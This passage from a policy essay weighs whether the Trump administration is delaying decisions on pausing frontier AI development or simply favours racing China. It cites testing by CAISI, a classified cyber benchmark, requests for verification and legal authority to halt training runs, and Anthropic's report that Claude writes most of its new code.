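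The other explanation is that officials are waiting to decide until they know more. They have built some of the means to act, including CAISI's tests, the classified cyber benchmark and the channel to Beijing. They were also willing to hold back leading models in June. Trump softened his language slightly on December 4, when he said that AI "might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", as Giella reported. A government might also have good reason to keep its terms for China private until it is ready to negotiate.

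The public record supports the first explanation more strongly, at least as an account of what Trump and Sacks want. Both have treated delay mainly as a loss to China, and Trump cut the one review period his staff had proposed. Events since May 2026 suggest that officials can depart from that view when a particular model frightens them, but they have not turned those departures into a rule for later models.

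Waiting to decide would be easier to defend if the administration were also preparing to act. It would need legal authority to stop a dangerous training run, a way to verify that China had stopped too, and partners who had agreed in advance to do the same. The employees asked for help with verification in July, and Amodei asked for the legal authority in November. There may be little time to prepare, because Anthropic said in June that its Claude models were already writing most of the code added to the company's own systems.
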